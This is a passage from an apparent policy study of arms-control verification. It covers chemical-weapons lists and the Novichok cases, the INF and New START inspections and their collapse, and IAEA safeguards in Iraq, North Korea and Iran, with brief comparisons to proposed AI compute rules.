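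Ten weeks later someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, with another Novichok agent. OPCW tests showed that the agent was closely related to the new entries but not covered by them. It may have been an old design, so the poisoners had not necessarily chosen it to avoid the list. Using it still breached the convention, for the same reason as in Salisbury.

Navalny died in prison in 2024. In November 2026 the British government told the convention's members that the poison was "highly likely" epibatidine, a toxin found in some South American frogs (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Epibatidine is not on the lists either, but both conventions ban it as a weapon because it is a toxin. Britain supports a proposed network of laboratories that could identify such toxins. The network would help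 investigators after an attack, but it would not send inspectors to a secret laboratory before one.

### Broad definitions and lists

| Case | Did a ban cover it? | Did a list trigger routine inspection? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet anthrax, 1979 | Yes | There was no list and there were no inspectors | Deaths, then defectors |
| Novichok in Salisbury, 2018 | Yes | No | A poisoning |
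| Novichok used on Navalny, 2020 | Yes | No, although related agents were listed | A poisoning |
| Tear gas in battle | Yes, although police may use it | No | Reports and samples from the battlefield |

The weak point of a definition based on purpose is its list of permitted purposes. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Britain accuses Russia of using it this way in Ukraine, and an investigation that Ukraine published in November 2026 reached the same conclusion. The exemption for law enforcement is also vague. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members decided only in 2021 that spraying such chemicals does not count as law enforcement.

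It is much harder to design a weapon that escapes a broad definition than one that escapes a list. Anyone can read a list and see what it leaves out, and amending one takes time. The Novichok agents went unlisted for more than 20 years after Mirzayanov described the programme. But inspectors can use a list to decide which sites to visit and what to look for. Without one, they have to judge what a laboratory is for, which is harder to prove and exposes more of the laboratory's secrets. The same choice arises for rules on AI, which can cover either a measured amount of computation or what a developer intends to do with it.

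Negotiators of the chemical convention tried to get the benefits of both approaches by using lists for routine inspections and a broad definition for the ban. They meant challenge inspections to cover illegal activities that were not on the lists. The Novichok programme was one such activity, and in more than 20 years no government asked for a challenge inspection.

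## Missile treaties with inspectors on site, 1987 to 2026

Between 1988 and 1991, American and Soviet officers inspected each other's missile sites more than 600 times under the INF Treaty. The two countries then extended inspection to their long-range nuclear weapons in the START treaty of 1991 and New START in 2010. New START expired in February 2026, almost six years after its inspections stopped.

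### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

In 1979 NATO responded to the Soviet SS-20 missile by deciding to deploy 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in western Europe, starting in 1983. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the negotiations, reports that the Soviet military supported the treaty because Soviet leaders saw these missiles as the most threatening weapons they faced.

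Reagan had proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles, but the Soviet government turned him down. In *No Losers*, an essay on the future of arms control, Perkovich counts this offer among the proposals that hawkish officials made partly to persuade Congress to fund new weapons. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted a less expensive military competition, and in February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev told him that only a major new offer could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Gorbachev then stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for one on long-range weapons and missile defence.

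The Soviet Union had already accepted foreign inspectors on a small scale. In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, it and 34 other countries agreed to let teams of four officers observe large military exercises. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, counts only five such inspections in 1987.

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviet side surprised it by agreeing. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz even deeper verification than the Americans were ready for. American intelligence agencies and weapons companies then considered what Soviet officers might see in the United States, and the American negotiators backed away from the proposal. The final treaty let inspectors visit only sites on an agreed list. American secrecy also kept inspection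 rights narrow in 1987, as Soviet secrecy had in 1963.

### How the INF inspections worked

The two governments first exchanged lists of every missile and launcher covered by the treaty, with its location and technical details, and then updated the lists every six months. The treaty required a missile awaiting destruction to be at a listed site or in transit between listed sites, and it limited each journey to 25 days (Reagan Library, 1987). The missile's owner had to report each move within 48 hours of its end.

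Inspectors then checked the lists in *baseline inspections*. In July and August 1988, American teams visited about 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams visited 31 American sites in western Europe and the United States. They recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to the chapters of Harahan's history on the Federation of American Scientists website. One team from each side also measured and weighed a sample of every missile type, so that later inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one.

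*Short-notice inspections* came next. A team flew to an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name a site to inspect. Its hosts then had nine hours to get it there, which is too short to empty a missile base without leaving traces. The inspection could last a full day. Each side could make 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total.

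Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. Soviet crews blew up most of theirs, while American crews clamped rocket motors to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the empty casings. The last missiles were destroyed in May 1991.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Range above 1,000 and up to 5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| Range 500 to 1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
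| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The total of 2,692 includes 239 Soviet SS-23s, a new missile that the Soviets said had a range of only 400 kilometres. Gorbachev gave it up to get the treaty, and his officers resented the concession. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads, and American engineers rebuilt the Pershing II warheads as aircraft bombs.

### The factory gate

Satellites could not verify that the Soviet Union had stopped making SS-20s. A plant at Votkinsk assembled both the SS-20 and the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not cover. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* reported in the last weeks of the negotiations that the lower stages of the two missiles looked the same from above. The Soviets might also have hidden an SS-20 inside the slightly larger canister of an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012).

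The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live at Votkinsk and watch the plant's gates and perimeter around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. At Votkinsk, any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 had to stop at the gate. The inspectors could measure its cargo, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. They also had a large X-ray machine called CargoScan, which imaged part of each missile through the wall of its railcar. The image showed whether the second stage belonged to an SS-20 without revealing much else about the SS-25.

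CargoScan arrived late because the machine was complicated and the two sides argued over how to use it. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who opposed the treaty, was among those who cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty. In March 1990 the Soviets sent several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the two governments took weeks to settle the dispute.

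Inspectors at one gate could not see a secret factory elsewhere. But the treaty also banned flight tests, and an army that cannot launch its hidden missiles for tests or training gradually loses confidence that they will work. An American diplomat interviewed in ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), part of a collection of diplomats' recollections, said inspections were to last 13 years because experts expected any hidden missiles to be obsolete by then. The inspections ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date.

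### Why a ban is easier to check than a ceiling

Suppose a state secretly keeps 50 banned missiles, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of being spotted by a satellite or a spy. The chance that at least one is spotted in the first year is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Under a complete ban, one sighting is enough to show a violation. If the treaty instead allows 200 missiles of that type, a rival would have to find more than 200 at about the same time.

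A ban also removes the lawful activity that could hide a violation. A state allowed to keep 200 missiles also has crews, spare parts, a factory and regular test flights, all of which could support 50 more. Under a ban, any of these is suspicious by itself.

Neither country was willing to give up all its long-range missiles, so START had to use ceilings. The negotiators also gave each truck- or rail-launched missile a *unique identifier*, a serial number that inspectors could check against the list of registered missiles. This provided part of the advantage of a ban, because any missile without a registered number was a violation, even if its owner was well below the ceiling.

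### From START to New START

START limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It counted missile warheads mostly by missile type, as SALT II had. It was in force from 1994 to 2009, and American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk gate until it expired.

New START, which took effect in 2011, had three limits:

| What New START counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 |
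| Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 700 |
| Missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 |

The third limit made breakout harder, because a state with hundreds of spare launchers could have loaded them quickly after leaving the treaty.

Verification began with declarations in which each government told the other, twice a year, how many missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads it had and where they were based. All missiles and bombers now carried unique identifiers, so each government could follow a particular missile from the factory to its silo and then to the scrapyard.

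Notifications kept this record current between declarations. Each side reported when a missile moved to another base, went in for repair or left service. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new missile left Votkinsk. This notice replaced the American inspectors at the gate and let the United States time its satellite observations. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. A false notification risked detection, because inspectors could visit a base and compare the missiles' serial numbers with the record.

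New START weakened the rules on flight-test data. START had banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and had required each side to hand over its recordings. Those rules settled the main dispute left over from SALT II. Under New START the parties exchanged data from at most five launches a year. They no longer needed the data to estimate how many warheads a missile could carry, because they would count the warheads on the missile itself.

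### Counting warheads without seeing them

Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots and places where crews had converted or dismantled launchers. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each, and then chose one missile.

The hosts removed the missile's nose cone, or took off its whole front section and brought it indoors. Before the inspectors came in, the hosts covered each warhead separately, which hid its shape but not its presence. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The inspectors learned how many warheads the missile carried but very little about how they were built.

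Inspecting only ten missiles a year can still expose a large violation. Suppose a country with 300 missiles puts three undeclared warheads on one missile in five, which adds 180 warheads, or about 12 per cent of the limit. If inspectors choose their ten missiles at random, they have an 89 per cent chance of opening at least one of these within a year (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the country cheats on only one missile in fifty, the chance falls to 18 per cent, but the country gains only 18 warheads.

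The inspectors could not check warheads in storage, because New START did not limit them. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that each country has about 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 of them deployed on long-range weapons. Either country could add hundreds of stored warheads to its existing missiles after leaving the treaty. New START would have revealed such a build-up while it was in force, but it let both countries keep the warheads they would need for one.

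Limits on deployed weapons still coincided with very large reductions. Perkovich gives peak stockpiles of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads. Much of the decline came from the end of the Cold War and Russia's poverty in the 1990s, so not all of it was due to the treaties, but they let each government see that the other was also reducing.

### What the missile treaties left out

The INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. None of the treaties included China, and none limited short-range nuclear weapons.

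| Outside the limits | Was it displacement? |
|---|---|
| American sea-launched cruise missiles | Mostly not. The US Navy had them before the INF Treaty |
| Russian cruise missiles on small ships | Partly. The ships did some of the work of banned missiles on land |
| Missiles with ranges just below 500 km | Yes, for Russia's Iskander |
| Chinese ground-launched missiles | No. China was not a party and had its own reasons |
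| Short-range nuclear warheads | Mostly not. Both countries had thousands before any treaty |
| Extra bombs and missiles on bombers | Very little. Neither side enlarged its bomber force to use the rule |
| Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile | Probably not. Russia wanted them to get past American missile defences |

Russia's Iskander missile, in service since 2006, filled the role of the SS-23 and has a declared range just below the INF limit. In October 2015 Russian warships on the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, about 1,500 kilometres away. Most of the ships weighed under 1,000 tonnes and could travel along Russia's rivers, so they could threaten much of Europe from inland waters. Russia would probably have built the Kalibr without the treaty, since many navies want cruise missiles, but the treaty made it more attractive to put the missile on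 such small ships.

After the INF Treaty, NATO also planned some displacement, considering a new ground-launched missile with a range of about 450 kilometres and a new nuclear missile for fighter aircraft. The United States cancelled both in 1990 and 1991, when the Soviet threat to western Europe was disappearing.

China, which was not a party to the INF Treaty, built the largest force of the kinds of missiles it banned. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 missiles and that about 95 per cent of them would have violated the treaty if China had joined. China wanted them for a possible war over Taiwan. The treaty did not cause this build-up, but it barred the United States from deploying similar land-based missiles in response.

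Allies' missiles were also exempt from the INF Treaty. In 1990 the American government learned that the Soviet Union had given SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing it. According to the study *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the three countries later chose to destroy the missiles and did so without INF inspectors.

Short-range weapons stayed outside the treaties partly because, as Perkovich notes, nobody could reliably verify whether an aircraft flying at these ranges carried nuclear or ordinary bombs. Bombers stayed nearly exempt under New START because negotiators considered them less suited to a surprise attack, since they take hours to reach their targets and governments can recall them. A B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles but counted as one warhead. This rule largely explains how each side could have about 1,700 deployed warheads under a limit of 1,550.

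In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. New START covered neither of these two. He said the new weapons were a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. If so, Russia built them because the ABM Treaty's limits had ended, not to get around New START. New START did cover Avangard, a gliding warhead launched on an ordinary long-range missile, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019.

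The clearest circumvention involved the RS-26, a truck-launched ballistic missile. The INF Treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance its owner had flown it in a test. In 2012 Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, just far enough to make it an intercontinental missile, and then tested it at about 2,000 kilometres. The missile was legal, though it would have been useful mainly against Europe. Russia later shelved it. In November 2024, after the INF Treaty had ended, Russia fired a missile called Oreshnik at Ukraine, and the Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26.

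### The 9M729

Russia broke the INF Treaty outright with the 9M729, a truck-launched cruise missile. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, and then from a truck at less than 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed the longer tests for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Each test might have been lawful for a different missile, but together they let Russia develop a truck-launched missile with a banned range. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly on a full tank, so the shorter truck tests did not bring the 9M729 within the limit.

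The tests began in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. American intelligence discovered the tests without inspectors on site, because the inspections had ended in 2001. Even if they had continued, inspectors could not have measured the missile's range by looking at it.

Russia at first denied that the missile existed. It later admitted having the 9M729 but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. In return, it accused the United States of violations, chiefly because American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland used a type of launcher that could fire cruise missiles from ships. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met to discuss these disputes but did not resolve them.

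The American government put pressure on Russia before leaving the INF Treaty. In December 2017 it sanctioned two Russian companies and began research on a ground-launched missile of its own. Russia kept deploying the 9M729 and had about four battalions by early 2019. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the US military test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile.

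Iklé had predicted this weak response in 1961. The United States could again build such missiles, and Russia kept the ones it already had. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country.

The violation probably gave Russia only a modest military advantage, since Russia could already fire similar missiles from ships and aircraft. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the balance of forces had turned against it since 1987. Officials in Washington had a reason to leave the treaty besides the violation, since they wanted land-based missiles in Asia to match China's. Better detection would not have removed Russia's motive to cheat or Washington's motive to leave.

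### How New START ended

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit Americans to its nuclear sites while the United States was helping Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Both countries stopped exchanging data but said they would keep to the limits. For the treaty's last three years each had to rely mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence.

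New START allowed only one extension, and the parties had already used it. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a bad deal and said he wanted a new one that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said the treaty had also ignored Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Russian officials replied that a wider treaty would also have to cover Britain and France.

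It was unclear whether any informal limit remained. Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had discussed observing the ceilings for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an extension could only be formal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two arms-control specialists, treated the reported arrangement as a handshake deal without definitions or verification. They expected American submarines to start carrying more warheads at sea, which Russia would have no way of counting. The US Navy could also reopen the 56 missile tubes it had disabled, four on each of its 14 missile submarines.

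The two governments had agreed in February to start talks quickly. In August a source said that there was no dialogue and no point in new Russian proposals, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good"). On 28 September Peskov said that the talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

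On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. In their declaration, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi proposed regular high-level meetings and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

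China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. Outlook India (2026) cites SIPRI's estimates of 620 Chinese warheads, 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian, and reports that China has added about 100 a year since 2023. Equal ceilings at the New START level would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze at current numbers would leave it with about an eighth of the American total. The Shenzhen declaration contains no numbers and no start date for the dialogue.

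## Nuclear safeguards and undeclared sites, 1991 to 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to establish that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making the material for them anywhere, whereas New START's inspectors visited bases that the other side had declared. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. That year they discovered a large Iraqi weapons programme, some of it next to buildings they had been inspecting for years.

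### Checking declared material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA checks, called *safeguards*, on its nuclear material.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion. Centrifuges can raise that share, a process called *enrichment*. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched from 20 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a *reprocessing* plant chemically separates it from the used fuel.

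Plant operators record how much nuclear material they receive, send out and hold, and their government reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record any movement. Inspectors also compare each plant's layout with its declared design, since an extra pipe could carry material past the instruments.

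The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might hide the diversion of its own nuclear material. The state could overstate how much was discarded as waste, replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors had left. Inspectors would miss the borrowing if they visited the two plants in different weeks, so they need seals and cameras as well as accounting records.

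The standard safeguards agreement also lets states take some nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors, once they have made an arrangement with the IAEA. A navy could then hold highly enriched uranium that inspectors do not check in the usual way.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

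| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

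Detection is useful only if it happens before the state has a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The monthly goal for metal does not meet this standard. A state that took 8 kilograms of plutonium metal the day after an inspection could turn it into finished weapon parts within ten days, nearly three weeks before the inspectors were due back. The state would still have to assemble the weapon, which conversion time does not include, but that might not take long.

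The quantities may also be too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with less.

### When the error is larger than a bomb

Accountants at a nuclear plant calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is rarely zero, even at a plant that diverts none, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes or leaves in the waste.

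Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent. That error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever more than 132 kilograms seem to be missing, they will raise a false alarm about one year in twenty when nothing has been taken. Stealing 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. A thief would have to take about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss from the accounts alone.

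Closing the accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant would process 667 kilograms between balances, so a 1 per cent error would be 6.7 kilograms, and the alarm would detect a theft of 8 kilograms about a third of the time. But a thief could take 700 grams a month instead. Adding up the monthly figures would reveal this only if the measurement errors cancelled out over the year, but an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still read high in June.

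Large discrepancies do occur. In 2003 Japan announced that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than predicted. It later attributed most of the difference to waste and radioactive decay, and nobody has shown that any plutonium went missing.

At large plants the IAEA therefore relies on more than the material balance. At Rokkasho, inspectors checked the pipework during construction, before concrete and radiation made parts of it inaccessible. Sensors track the liquid in the tanks, and an on-site laboratory analyses samples quickly. The IAEA also planned to keep inspectors there around the clock during operation. These measures do little to reduce the 80-kilogram uncertainty, but they make it hard for anyone to carry plutonium out of the building without passing a camera or a radiation detector.

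### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked two small reactors and their fuel. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all the declared material in place.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. In June a team reached a military site near Fallujah as trucks were leaving by another gate. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed the trucks' loads, which were parts of calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. In September another team found documents on weapon design in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors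 in a car park for four days because they refused to hand the documents over.

Iraq had been building two calutron plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, as well as centrifuge workshops and a weapons centre at Al Atheer. Thousands of people worked on the programme. At Tuwaitha, scientists had studied enrichment in buildings near the inspected reactors and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. Inspectors had not entered those buildings, because routine inspections covered only agreed points where declared material was supposed to be.

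Iraq had turned to enrichment in earnest after Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. Calutrons and centrifuges were easier to hide than a large reactor, and they gave Iraq a way to build a bomb without using safeguarded material.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash plan to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make one bomb by about April 1991. It expected to do much of the work between inspections. Allied bombing interrupted the plan in January 1991, and Iraq admitted to it only in 1995. Even perfect accounting would have found nothing wrong at the November 1990 inspection, and Iraq might have converted the uranium to metal before the next one.

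### Looking for what a state has not declared

In their study of how inspectors' working culture developed, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the most significant changes in safeguards came after 1991. In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, which aimed to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

Environmental sampling made the biggest technical difference. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, and laboratories measure the uranium or plutonium in single particles of dust. The proportions of isotopes show how highly enriched the uranium is, even if the plant's records are false. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of material, and the particles are very hard to clean away.

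The IAEA also began to use intelligence from governments. This is delicate because governments have their own interests and can be wrong. In 2002 the United States claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November, and by March 2003 they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of this. They also found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no revived programme.

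In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a state's ordinary safeguards agreement. It widens what the state must declare and where inspectors can go.

| | Ordinary safeguards agreement | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and ore plants | No routine safeguards | The state reports their location and capacity |
| Centrifuge manufacture | No routine declarations | The state reports it |
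| Research that uses no nuclear material | Not declared | The state reports work related to the fuel cycle |
| Other buildings on a nuclear site | Normally closed to inspectors | Access at as little as two hours' notice during a visit |
| Places elsewhere | Special inspection, which a state can resist | Access at 24 hours' notice in specified cases |

Even under the protocol, inspectors need a reason to visit a site, such as an inconsistency between a declaration and a satellite image, and at some sites they may only take samples. The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden nuclear work.

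### North Korea

North Korea was the first hard test of the new methods. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. One kind of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared.

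American satellite photographs then showed what seemed to be two hidden waste storage sites at Yongbyon. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT, though it later suspended the decision. The inspectors had detected a false declaration but could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

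North Korea shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant under a 1994 deal with the United States, and inspectors stayed to watch them. The freeze held for eight years and was easy to verify, but it left about 8,000 used fuel rods in the country, containing enough plutonium for several bombs. In the late 1990s North Korea bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and began to work on uranium. This broke its wider promises and followed the usual pattern of displacement, as effort moved from a reactor that satellites could see to machines that fit inside an ordinary building.

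The United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment in October 2002, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, began reprocessing the fuel rods in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 and had to leave again in April 2009. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists about 2,000 centrifuges in a building at Yongbyon that inspectors had known as part of a fuel factory. Few specialists believed that anyone could have built and mastered such a plant in 19 months, so North Korea had probably gained experience with centrifuges at another site first.

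The IAEA now follows North Korea's nuclear programme through satellite images and published information. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that enrichment is believed to take place at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, and that workers had finished the exterior of another extension at Yongbyon by late October 2026. Satellite images cannot show how many centrifuges are inside.

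### The Iran agreement and the supply chain

Outsiders exposed Iran's main secret sites. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant under construction at Natanz in 2002. The United States, Britain and France revealed another, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about Fordow a few days earlier and claimed this was soon enough under an old rule, which required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The newer version, which Iran had accepted in 2003 and then renounced, required notice as soon as the government decided to build. The IAEA replied that Iran could not renounce the newer rule on its own.

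Sampling worked well in Iran. In 2003, Iran delayed inspectors' access to the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building before letting them in. They still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Years later, Crisis Group recorded that inspectors had used the Additional Protocol to take samples at one of two places they had asked to see.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. The other governments wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. The agreement also extended monitoring to the steps before enrichment.

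| Step | What the agreement added | Planned duration |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Monitoring of all ore concentrate that Iran produced or imported | 25 years |
| Centrifuge parts | Monitoring of the rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest parts to make | 20 years |
| Imports | Approval of nuclear-related and dual-use purchases through a joint channel | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Natanz | Daily access for inspectors, and instruments that measured enrichment continuously | 15 years |
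| Suspicious places | A decision on access within 24 days | 15 years |

Critics complained that 24 days was long enough to clean a building. This was doubtful if the work had involved uranium, as the Tehran workshop had shown, but more plausible if the building had been used to make centrifuge parts or test explosives without uranium.

The checks on ore and rotors at declared sites also helped in the search for undeclared ones. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors account for every tonne of ore and every rotor, Iran cannot supply a secret plant from its declared mines and factories without leaving a gap in the figures. It would have to build a secret mine and a secret rotor factory too. If each hidden facility has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposure each year, the chance of exposure within three years is 27 per cent for a single facility (1 − 0.9³)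 and 72 per cent for at least one facility in a chain of four (1 − 0.9¹²).

This method depends on an input that is scarce, hard to make and countable from the start. Proposals to keep accounts of AI chips rest on the same idea. The method is also fairly cheap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring the agreement at €10.4 million a year.

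### After Iran cut off access

The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Inspectors kept visiting the declared plants, almost daily by 2025, so they knew a lot about the uranium but much less about how many centrifuges Iran was making.

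On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it the next morning. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the visit never took place. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

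The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's stock, which was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By the usual measure, uranium at 60 per cent has had about 99 per cent of the enrichment work it needs to reach 90 per cent. A plant with a single group of about 170 of Iran's better centrifuges would be far easier to hide than Natanz, and it could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in roughly three weeks if the centrifuges worked as well as outside specialists estimate.

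Iran's stock of nuclear material probably survived the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally check such material every month. By November 2026, they had not checked it for 17 months.

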